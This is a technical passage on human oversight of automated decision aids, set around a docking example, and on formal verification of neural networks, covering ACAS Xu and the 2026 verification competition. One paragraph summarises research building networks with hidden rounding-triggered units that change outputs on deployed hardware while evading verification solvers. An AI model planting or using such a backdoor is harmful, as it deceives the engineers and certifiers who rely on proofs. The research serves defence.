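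Procter and Rouncefield call this pattern "trust contours". Controllers trust a tool more in some situations than in others, and they revise these judgements as they gain experience. Their follow-up paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), describes how controllers decide when to doubt a tool. They remember unusual cases in which it failed, use their understanding of how it works, and compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

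These findings seriously challenge the use of single trust scores. Suppose two controllers each rate a tool 9 out of 10, and it is right 90 percent of the time. Both seem perfectly calibrated, but if only one knows when the tool is wrong, only that controller is likely to catch the errors. Lee and See's idea of specificity already allows for this difference, but an overall score hides it. A docking team could instead ask operators how far they would trust the distance reading with the sun behind the camera, to its side and in front of it, and compare each answer with the measured accuracy in that lighting.

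Procter and Rouncefield did not count how often controllers dismissed a real conflict or accepted a false one, so the study does not show how good the controllers' judgement is. The controllers had also learned the tools through long use, and the tools warned of conflicts rather than proposing actions. Retraining a learned agent could suddenly change where it makes errors, and the controllers' experience would then mislead them.

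### How many failures a trial needs

If the docking system makes one wrong recommendation in 1,000, operators will rarely see one, and a team that waits for errors will learn almost nothing about overreliance. It has to seed failures, meaning that it deliberately inserts wrong recommendations into the simulation. Even the 20 in the invented trial are too few. With 12 of 20 followed, the true rate of overreliance could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Standard formulas give the number needed for different purposes:

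| Purpose | Independent seeded failures |
|---|---|
| Estimate overreliance of about 60% to within 10 points | 93 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 369 |
| Detect a drop from 60% to 40% between two displays, with 80% power | About 95 per display |
| Show that operators miss fewer than 10% of failures | 29, all caught |
| Show that they miss fewer than 1% | 299, all caught |

Some operators are consistently better than others, so one operator's responses to several failures are not independent. For m failures per operator, the required number of failures grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between operators. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, 63 percent of the variation in catching missed conflicts was within individuals, which suggests a ρ of about 0.37. With six failures each, the factor is 2.85, and the team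 needs about 265 failures and 45 operators to replace the 93 independent failures. Adding operators helps much more than adding failures per operator, because even with 20 failures each, the team would still need 38 operators.

Frequent failures also change how people behave. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a driving study, warns that participants can become highly practised at handling a few failure types if they see them repeatedly. Varying the type and timing helps, but operators will still learn that the system fails often, and they should act on that knowledge. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling real signals from noise. With the docking costs, it says to override when the evidence is more likely under a wrong recommendation than under a right one by a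 factor of at least

(chance of right ÷ chance of wrong) × (1 ÷ 9)

In the trial, this ratio is 9 ÷ 9 = 1, so any evidence that favours an error justifies an override. If the system makes one error in 1,000 decisions, the ratio is 999 ÷ 9 = 111, and operators should require much stronger evidence before overriding the system.

An operator who behaved in service as in the trial could do more harm than good. Over 1,000 decisions with one system error, 60 percent overreliance would cause an average loss of 5.4 units, and 5 percent underreliance would cause a loss of about 50. Following every recommendation would cause a loss of only 9. The team should therefore report the two rates separately and recalculate the total loss for the failure rate it expects in flight.

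The team can measure how operators respond to a real surprise by giving each one a long run without errors and then a single failure near the end. This works only once per person. A small mission might have 12 qualified operators, and if all 12 caught the failure, the team could rule out only miss rates above 22 percent.

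## Designing displays and training that improve reliance

When seeded failures show that operators miss errors, the team still has to decide what to change. In the trial of 200 docking decisions, following 12 wrong recommendations caused 108 of the 117 units of harm, so a new display or training course should mainly help operators reject wrong recommendations. Several tested displays mainly help people accept right ones, which would prevent much less harm here.

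### Showing goals, reasons and predictions

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next. The model sorts the information a system can display about itself into three levels. For the docking craft that halts at 80 m, they might look like this:

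| Level | Content | Message on the display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal and current action | Holding at 80 m before resuming the approach |
| 2 | Reasoning | Distance estimate too uncertain to continue |
| 3 | Predicted outcome | Craft will drift out of its permitted corridor in 5 minutes |

An operator who can see the system's reasons can compare them with other information and notice what the system has missed. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested this with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, outside information such as the commander's intent made the recommended plan wrong. Performance,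 trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while response time and workload did not. But participants had good reason to check an agent that was wrong so often, and operators would have far less reason to check a docking system, which would be wrong much less often.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that students accepted right advice more often when a display explained it, but did not reject wrong advice more often. In the experiment, 131 students chose between two vehicles in each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. In half of the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. This fuller display increased acceptance of right advice by 0.70 standard deviations for students who saw no confidence information and by 0.57 for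 those who did, which is medium to large by the usual convention. Students also decided faster and reported less workload and more trust.

This would be a poor result for the docking team, because even a display that prevented all nine needless holds would remove only 9 of the 117 units of harm. The fuller display probably made the advice easier to follow without making it much easier to check, which may explain why it didn't help with wrong advice. To find an error, a student had to notice that a symbol on the map was missing from a graph, or that a number beside it was incorrect. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors of the same kind.

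*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in which licensed nuclear operators used transparent displays in a full-scale control room simulator. In the first two, the displays showed what individual automatic controllers and protection systems were doing, and the crews performed better. In the third, software carried out whole operating procedures and had its own display, and the benefit disappeared. A docking controller is closer to the third case because it makes a series of linked decisions.

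*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) concluded that researchers had not validated the SAT model. Experiments assigned different content to the same level of the model, and they found few, weak effects on situation awareness. Results with professionals are somewhat better. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that studies with experts have generally found that transparency improves performance. Its examples include the nuclear trials, despite their third experiment, and an experiment with 34 ship navigators by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*.

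Designers sometimes hide automation on purpose. Skraaning and colleagues point out that electronic stability control in cars works silently and saves thousands of lives a year. Boeing treated MCAS the same way. It considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but later merged this with the failure indicator of another system. But Boeing relied on pilots to counteract a faulty MCAS, whereas nobody expects a driver to take over from stability control. People who serve as the backup for an automatic function need to know what it is doing.

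### Showing confidence

In the 2024 experiment, students who saw how confident the software was did no better overall than those who didn't, although this information should help operators recognize when to be suspicious. About half of the students saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90 or 60 percent. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice.

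This result was predictable. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, following advice is the better choice whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Both 90 and 60 percent exceed that threshold, so even an ideal user would have followed the advice every time and gained nothing from the label alone. Students could still have used the label to decide when to study the graphs more closely, but the researchers found no sign that they did.

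Pilots did benefit from a confidence display in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which the 2024 paper summarises. A decision aid advised them on how to respond to ice on their aircraft, and those who saw its current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Here the advice was right 89 percent of the time at high confidence and only 25 percent at low confidence, so the two levels called for different actions. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which was reasonable but meant overriding the aid in the one case in four when it was right.

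A team can therefore check whether a confidence display is worth building before it recruits operators. Given the consequences of a wrong decision in docking, the threshold is 90 percent, so a drop from 98 to 60 percent should change the operator's decision, but a drop to 93 should not. The displayed confidence also has to be accurate in unfamiliar conditions such as glare, when the network's own confidence may stay high.

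Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding information about uncertainty to a transparent display did not increase operators' trust any further. This is not a reason to leave it out, since its purpose is to help operators decide when to trust the system.

### Why explanations help in some experiments and mislead in others

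In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer the law school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. About 100 people took part in each condition. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Highlighting the words behind the answer as well added nothing, with accuracy at 88 percent.

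The average combined two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, more people rated the explanations as useful, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful result in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. Participants chose which of four maze exits was correct, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the recommended exit, and the path went through a wall if the advice was wrong. In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no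 clear difference in smaller ones. In a second study, overreliance was higher with written directions ("left, up, right") than with the highlighted path. In an exploratory comparison, the written directions were no better than no explanation.

They attribute these results to the effort that checking takes. People can solve a small maze easily without help, so an explanation saves them little effort. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can follow a highlighted line and see whether it crosses a wall. Written directions contain the same information, but checking them is almost as much work as solving the maze.

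A check must be easy to do and must also reveal the error. For each law question, the researchers had written a plausible argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. The arguments were quick to read, but they could make a wrong answer convincing.

The docking costs can express both conditions together. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is right, k the cost of checking it, and r the share of wrong recommendations that the check reveals. If the operator would otherwise follow the recommendation, and the check never raises a false alarm, checking is worthwhile when

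k < 9 × (1 − p) × r

Without glare, p is 0.98 and the right-hand side is 0.18 × r, so a check that costs 0.3 isn't worthwhile even if it catches every error. If an explanation lowers the cost to 0.1, checking is worthwhile as long as it reveals at least 56 percent of errors. If an explanation looks equally convincing for right and wrong recommendations, r is zero and the explanation isn't worth an operator's time. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that the money people could earn for correct answers affected their overreliance. This fits the formula, because larger rewards raise the cost of a mistake, which is 9 here.

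Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found, in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, that explanations based on the AI's input features reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. This seems to contradict the maze result, but the difference probably lies in what people need to know to check the explanation. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but a person almost has to know the answer already to judge whether the AI weighted each feature correctly. Bansal's results on book reviews fit this pattern. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and highlighting the AI's reasons made people more accurate when the AI was wrong.

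Operators may find past examples easier to check than lists of features. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* found that feature-based explanations increased overreliance, while people who saw examples made better decisions. A docking display could show the most similar earlier camera image and the error in the software's distance estimate for that image.

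Icing is a good test of these conditions in a cockpit. Ice on either the wings or the tail can cause a stall during an approach, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power in a wing stall, but pulls back and raises the flaps in a tail stall. If a decision aid diagnoses a tail stall and lists temperature, cloud and airspeed as its main reasons, checking them would not reveal a wrong diagnosis, because all three could be the same in a wing stall.

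Suppose instead that the aid gives its reason as "shaking in the control column after flaps extended". A tail stall typically shakes the column, while a wing stall shakes the whole aircraft. A pilot who knows this can feel the difference in a second or two and could reject a wrong diagnosis in time. The second explanation is therefore much more useful, but only to pilots who have learned the signs. The confidence display in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment also helped pilots judge the advice quickly, because it took only a glance to read and its levels separated good advice from bad fairly well.

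### Asking operators to commit first

Even an easy check is useless if operators don't make it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. They tested three forms of what they call cognitive forcing to interrupt this habit, in which people had to decide before seeing the recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it.

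These methods reduced overreliance, but they also made people follow correct advice less often, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a team that chose its display by asking operators which one they prefer could easily pick the wrong one.

A milder method is to give a partial explanation that the user has to complete. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for shortest paths and 210 who corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

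*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) recommends the opposite, that a system present its advice before the controller decides. This makes sense if the aim is to save time and avoid conflicts between the controller's decisions and the software's advice. But if the controller is there to catch the software's errors, it is more valuable for the controller to make an independent judgement first.

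For docking, the team could ask operators to record whether the sun is in the camera image before the recommendation appears, instead of asking them to commit to a decision. This takes a few seconds and directs attention to the condition that makes the software fail. When the operator has only 30 seconds to act, even this may take too long, and the software should detect the glare itself.

### Matching the operator's own strategy

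Controllers may find advice easier to judge if it resembles what they would have done. In an earlier European project called MUFASA, 16 air traffic controllers received advice that replayed their own past solutions, disguised so that they would not recognise them. They accepted this advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded faster.

MAHALO, a later project funded by the European air traffic research programme SESAR, tried to achieve this with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed simulator trials with 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts between aircraft by hand. Four to six weeks later, they responded to advice based on their own habits (personal), on the habits of the group, or on a calculation that ignored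 both (optimal). The display showed the advised heading alone, with a diagram of the safe headings, or with both the diagram and a short text explaining the solution.

| Trial | Separation that the optimal advice aimed for | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimal, over personal and group |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
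| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimal, over group |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, over optimal |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. Their results support this only weakly, since controllers clearly preferred personal to optimal advice in one of the four trials and preferred the optimal advice in another. One problem was that each personal model rested on only six solutions to a given conflict, and most controllers solved it inconsistently. The researchers had too little data to train individual networks, so they built the personal models from patterns they found in each controller's solutions.

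The extra information on the display had no overall effect on the controllers' responses, but it helped them see how much separation the advice was meant to produce. In scenario B in Italy, the researchers split the controllers by how close their own preferred separation was to that of the optimal advice. With the fullest display, the median change in separation was zero in the closer group and 2.57 nautical miles in the other.

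This is a reason not to treat acceptance as the goal, since a clear display should lead people to reject advice they have good reason to dislike. But the trials compared different ways of solving a conflict and did not test whether controllers would catch unsafe advice. Cocchioni and colleagues go further and conclude from MAHALO that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is doing the right thing. However, controllers need transparency most when the system is wrong, and they cannot know in advance when that will be.

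The preliminary Project Bluebird sessions support the broader finding that controllers judge software by their own working methods. Procter and colleagues report that controllers might not trust even a transparent, safe agent if it did not meet their standards of good controlling.

A docking system that learns to approach as its operator does will also learn the operator's mistakes, and the operator will probably approve them. Designers could instead match only preferences that do not affect safety, such as where the craft pauses, and keep the safety limits the same for every operator.

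### Ease of use and trust

NASA expects astronauts on distant missions to plan more of their own work, because messages to Earth and back will take too long. Today, flight controllers write the schedule and astronauts follow it. *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy* (Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski) studies Playbook, a tool in which users drag activities onto a timeline. Playbook marks in red any activity that breaks a constraint.

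Thirty-one people, most with little scheduling experience, used a scheduling tool either to build a schedule of 24 activities or to rearrange an existing one. After nine trials, their average trust in the tool was 5.94 on a seven-point scale. Trust was not significantly related to their workload, experience or general tendency to trust automation. It was closely correlated with how attractive (0.69) and efficient (0.64) they found the tool, and less so with how easy they found it to understand (0.41).

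Marquez and colleagues recommend making such tools easier to use because this promotes trust. That is reasonable for Playbook, which worked reliably throughout the experiment. But we can't tell from this whether users would have noticed an error, and people might trust an attractive tool just as much if it failed. NASA could test this by making Playbook miss a constraint. A user who has learned to look only for red marks would probably accept the flawed schedule.

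### Training on failures

Long explanations suit training better than live operations. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a tool that lets controllers replay how the agent handled each conflict, including how it classified the conflict and which strategy it chose. Its designers intend the tool for training and review because they expect this much detail would burden controllers during routine work.

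Letting operators experience system failures in training should help because they learn that the system can be wrong and what its errors look like. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who managed a simulated life-support system using a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but their checks were still incomplete.

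Operators who see failures without learning what causes them may also come to trust the system less in every situation, even those it handles well. One of Bansal's participants stopped taking the AI's advice on book reviews after two mistakes, although the AI was right 84 percent of the time. Controllers in the Bluebird sessions likewise described becoming more negative each time an agent repeated a mistake.

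The docking team should therefore show operators what causes each failure. Operators could predict how accurate the distance reading will be in each kind of lighting and then see the true distance. The instructor should also tell them how often each condition occurs in flight, since failures will be much more common in training.

### How failure looks in service

A display that encourages overreliance can look successful if speed is the only measure. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task. With explanations, people finished sooner but were no less likely to follow wrong advice, and sometimes more likely.

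After launch, the docking team will rarely know at once whether a recommendation was wrong, so it has to look for indirect signs. Suppose that over six months the median time to accept a recommendation falls from 14 seconds to 5, and the share of cases in which operators open the camera image falls from 70 percent to 20. The operators may have become careless, or they may have learned which cases need checking. If they accept recommendations just as quickly in glare as without it, they have become careless.

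The most visible sign of too many false alarms is that people switch alerts off. On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill while approaching Guam, and 228 people died. Air traffic control had a system that warned when an aircraft was too low, but the FAA had disabled it over most of the area because of frequent false alarms. US investigators found that the system, if fully enabled, would have given a warning about a minute before the crash. A mission team should record each silenced alert and the reason, and correct the cause of the false alarms before operators get used to working without the alert.

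## Proving properties of a neural network before flight

Operators have fewer errors to catch if engineers find them before flight. For some requirements, engineers can prove, not just test, that no input in a given range leads to a wrong output, using the same kind of solver that produces formal explanations.

### Turning a requirement into a search

A network only turns numbers into other numbers, so engineers have to restate each requirement as a claim about its inputs and outputs. Suppose the docking team wants firm braking whenever the craft is near the target and almost at its speed limit. With d as the distance in metres and v as the closing speed in m/s, the claim might be:

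if 50 ≤ d ≤ 100 and 0.18 + 0.002 × d ≤ v ≤ 0.2 + 0.002 × d, then braking ≥ 50 percent

The solver searches for a counterexample, an input that meets these conditions but makes the network brake at less than 50 percent. If it finds one, engineers can confirm it by running the network on that input. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the claim holds for the whole range, including untested states. The solver can also run out of time before it proves or disproves the claim.

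Even a proof of this claim would not show that the craft keeps to its speed limit, because that also depends on how the craft moves after each command.

### A small network by hand

Many networks consist mainly of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up with a constant. It outputs the sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

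Proofs about a neural network are hard because its units switch on and off as the inputs change. If engineers knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and proofs would be easy.

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose engineers want to prove that y is at most 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is to calculate interval bounds, the lowest and highest values each unit could have. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is too high to prove the property, although the property is true. The two units are never on together, so y is the difference between a and b and cannot exceed 1. The interval calculation ignores this relationship between the units.

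The solver can solve the problem by splitting it into cases:

- If a ≥ b, the second unit is off, so y = a − b, which is at most 1.
- If b ≥ a, the first unit is off, so y = b − a, which is also at most 1.

Every input belongs to at least one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.5.

Linear bounds are tighter than interval bounds because they keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

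ReLU(x) ≤ u × (x − l) ÷ (u − l)

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so the two units output at most (a − b + 1) ÷ 2 and (b − a + 1) ÷ 2. When the solver adds these bounds, a and b cancel, leaving y ≤ 1. Linear bounds therefore prove this property without splitting.

Linear bounds cannot always prove a true property. For example, y ≤ a + b is true, but when a and b are both 0, the linear bound allows y to be as high as 1, while the property requires it to be 0. Splitting the problem into two cases proves the property. If a ≥ b, then y = a − b, which cannot exceed a + b because b is not negative. The case a < b works the same way.

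Modern solvers combine the two steps in a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate bounds, split on one unit if the bounds are too loose, and repeat for each case until they have proved every case or found a counterexample. If the network has few inputs, they can split the input ranges instead. Cutting a and b at 0.5 gives four boxes, and even interval bounds give y ≤ 1 in each.

In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every unit, so 300 units could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Solvers are still useful because good bounds usually rule out one of the two cases for most units, so the solver doesn't have to check both.

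### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems designed as a successor to TCAS. Its original logic was a table of the best action for each situation, which took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

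Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) has its own network. Each network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

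Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a unit's input and output disagree for a while, repairs the disagreement, and splits only if the same unit keeps needing repairs. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units settled all the others. They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
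|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours, without the timeouts |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 8 hours |
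| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not reported |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Checking all ten properties took about ten days of computing, not counting the timeouts. The last counterexample in the results table was a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the advice in the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

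### Solver performance in 2026

Researchers have held a yearly competition for these solvers since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 solvers performed. One of the competition's tests uses ACAS Xu and has 186 queries, each with a 116-second limit. Three solvers answered every query, each producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

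PyRAT, a solver from the French research institute CEA-List, proved the first property in the table in under three seconds on each of the 45 networks. Reluplex had needed an average of more than two and a half hours for each network on which it succeeded. The strong-turn property, on which Reluplex had timed out, is false, and the winning solver found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Some of this improvement comes from faster hardware, since most of the 2026 solvers ran on graphics processors.

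The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 percent. The networks ranged from 275 to 138 million adjustable numbers, but size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Queries | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
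| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 348 s | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 1,200 s | 100% |

The largest network was easier to verify than the transformers, partly because some of its queries change only a single pixel. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU units.

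These percentages do not predict how a solver would do on a new network. The transformer and CIFAR-100 tests leave out queries that a simple method could already prove, which makes these tests harder than ordinary work. But developers could tune their solvers' settings for each set of networks.

A docking controller with a few inputs is much closer to ACAS Xu than to an image classifier, so engineers could probably check many of its properties in an afternoon. The claim about firm braking is also easier to write down now, because its speed range depends on distance, and the competition's standard file format could not express such relations until version 2.0 came out in 2026.

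### When the specification is the problem

A solver checks only the properties it is given, so it cannot detect that one is missing, such as the docking requirement the team forgot to specify.

A requirement can also be too strict, as one was for ACAS Xu. It said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst choice when the other aircraft is far away, and Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. Engineers therefore have to examine each counterexample before they retrain a network, since the mistake may be in the requirement.

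A proved property can also cover less than its description suggests. The property about an approaching aircraft straight ahead applies only when the two aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds they close at about 1,940 feet per second, so they cross that range of distances in about 0.15 seconds and are less than a second from collision when they enter it. A turn of 3 degrees per second would hardly help by then. The proof is a useful check that the network behaves sensibly, but a certifier who read only the description would greatly overestimate how much it guarantees against head-on collisions.

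### Camera images

The docking team would most like to prove that its image software is accurate, for example that the reported distance is within 5 m of the truth for every image of the target taken from 100 m. A solver cannot check this claim because nobody can write down the set of images it covers. A 640 by 480 image has 307,200 pixels, and no list of ranges for the pixel values includes every view of the target in every kind of light while excluding everything else.

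Engineers usually prove local robustness instead. They show that the network gives the same answer for one image and for every image whose pixels each differ from it by at most a small bound. For the transformers in the competition, the bound was 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an ordinary digital image. Sun glare changes many pixels far more than that. Another set of queries, for indoor robots, covers camera movement, but only tiny amounts, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of these 100 queries, but we can infer little from that about a camera that moves several metres.

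A more ambitious method replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. One set of competition queries applies this method to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces the image the controller would see. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with only four inputs. Nine solvers answered all 60 queries about this network.

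The proof then covers every image the generator can produce within those ranges, but no others. If the docking team trained a generator only on approaches with the sun behind the camera, the proof would omit glare just as the original tests did. The team would have to show separately that the generator's images include the images the real camera records, and it could do that only by comparing samples.

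### The network on the flight processor

Most solvers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A flight computer normally uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so it has to round some results. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. Double precision gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting 16,777,216 from itself before adding 1 gives 1 in either format.

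Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this to build networks that mislead solvers. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a few units that detect such rounding differences and change the answer. One version was right on 98.11 percent of test images in double precision and 0.11 percent in single precision. Another was right on 98.11 percent with a graphics processor and 0.11 percent with an ordinary processor, using the same software library and processing ten images at a time. Each of the ten solver configurations they tested failed to detect the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks.

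Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, so these results matter most if a team gets its network from a supplier it does not fully trust. In a network trained normally, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, but even a slight change can invalidate a proof if the property holds by a tiny margin. If rounding can change the docking controller's braking by at most 0.1 percentage points, the team could prove that the controller brakes at 50.1 percent or more, which would guarantee at least 50 percent in flight.

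Flight computers have an advantage here because engineers can make them perform the same operations in the same order every time. Szász and colleagues conclude that calculated bounds hold for the deployed network if the solver uses exactly the same order, precision and rounding. The team then has to verify the version that will fly, and verify it again if a new compiler changes the order of the additions. Engineers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with a set number of decimal or binary places, because they can limit its rounding error in advance.

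### When the solver is wrong

Solvers are complicated programs and have bugs. Katz and colleagues warned that Reluplex could not guarantee correct results because it used floating-point arithmetic, although it checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps. It may have made a mistake on ACAS Xu, where it reported counterexamples to the second property in the table on 35 of 36 networks. If the competition lists its queries in order of property and network, as its other results suggest, several solvers have since proved this property on two of those 36 networks. At least one of the 2017 counterexamples would then be false.

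In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 solvers gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT did so 94 times and α,β-CROWN once.

The true number of errors could be higher. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so when solvers return conflicting results, the organisers accept a violation only if a solver produces a working counterexample. A false proof goes unnoticed if no other solver finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, tests selected inputs and estimates the output range from them. Its developer acknowledges that this is not proof, yet SobolBox reported 115 ACAS Xu properties as proved and received no penalty.

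The transformer queries show how hard this can be to resolve. A solver called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these networks, but it received ten penalties on other tests. Nearly all the queries with known counterexamples had also been removed from the transformer set, so it is poor at revealing false proofs. Two other sets of queries address this problem directly. One contains counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there. The other uses networks built from logic puzzles with known answers.

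### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A solver can make its proofs checkable too by writing out a certificate, which records each proof's steps so that a much simpler program can verify them.

For the small network above, the certificate is short. When a ≥ b, the output is y = a − b, and the input ranges give a ≤ 1 and −b ≤ 0. Adding these gives y ≤ 1, so y cannot exceed 1.5. The certificate lists which inequalities to add and how often to use each one. Without any searching, the checker does the addition, repeats it for b ≥ a, and confirms that the two cases cover every input. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates of this kind that use exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the check. Engineers then need to trust only the checker.

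The solver Vibecheck came second in the competition with no penalties. Two researchers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A certifier would have good reason to hesitate over code written this way, but with a certificate it would not matter how the solver was written.

The checker must also be correct. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the checker in Marabou, a later solver from the Reluplex team, also uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that a mature solver is too complex to verify directly and describes the first checker for neural network proofs that has itself been proved correct.

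Certificates can also be extremely large, since a proof may involve a very large number of cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove steps that the final proof does not need. This made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but verification itself took 7 to 20 percent longer. Existing certificate tools also do not support solvers that save time by first simplifying the network. For these solvers, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) suggests a certificate in two parts, one for the simplified network and one showing that its result also applies to the original.

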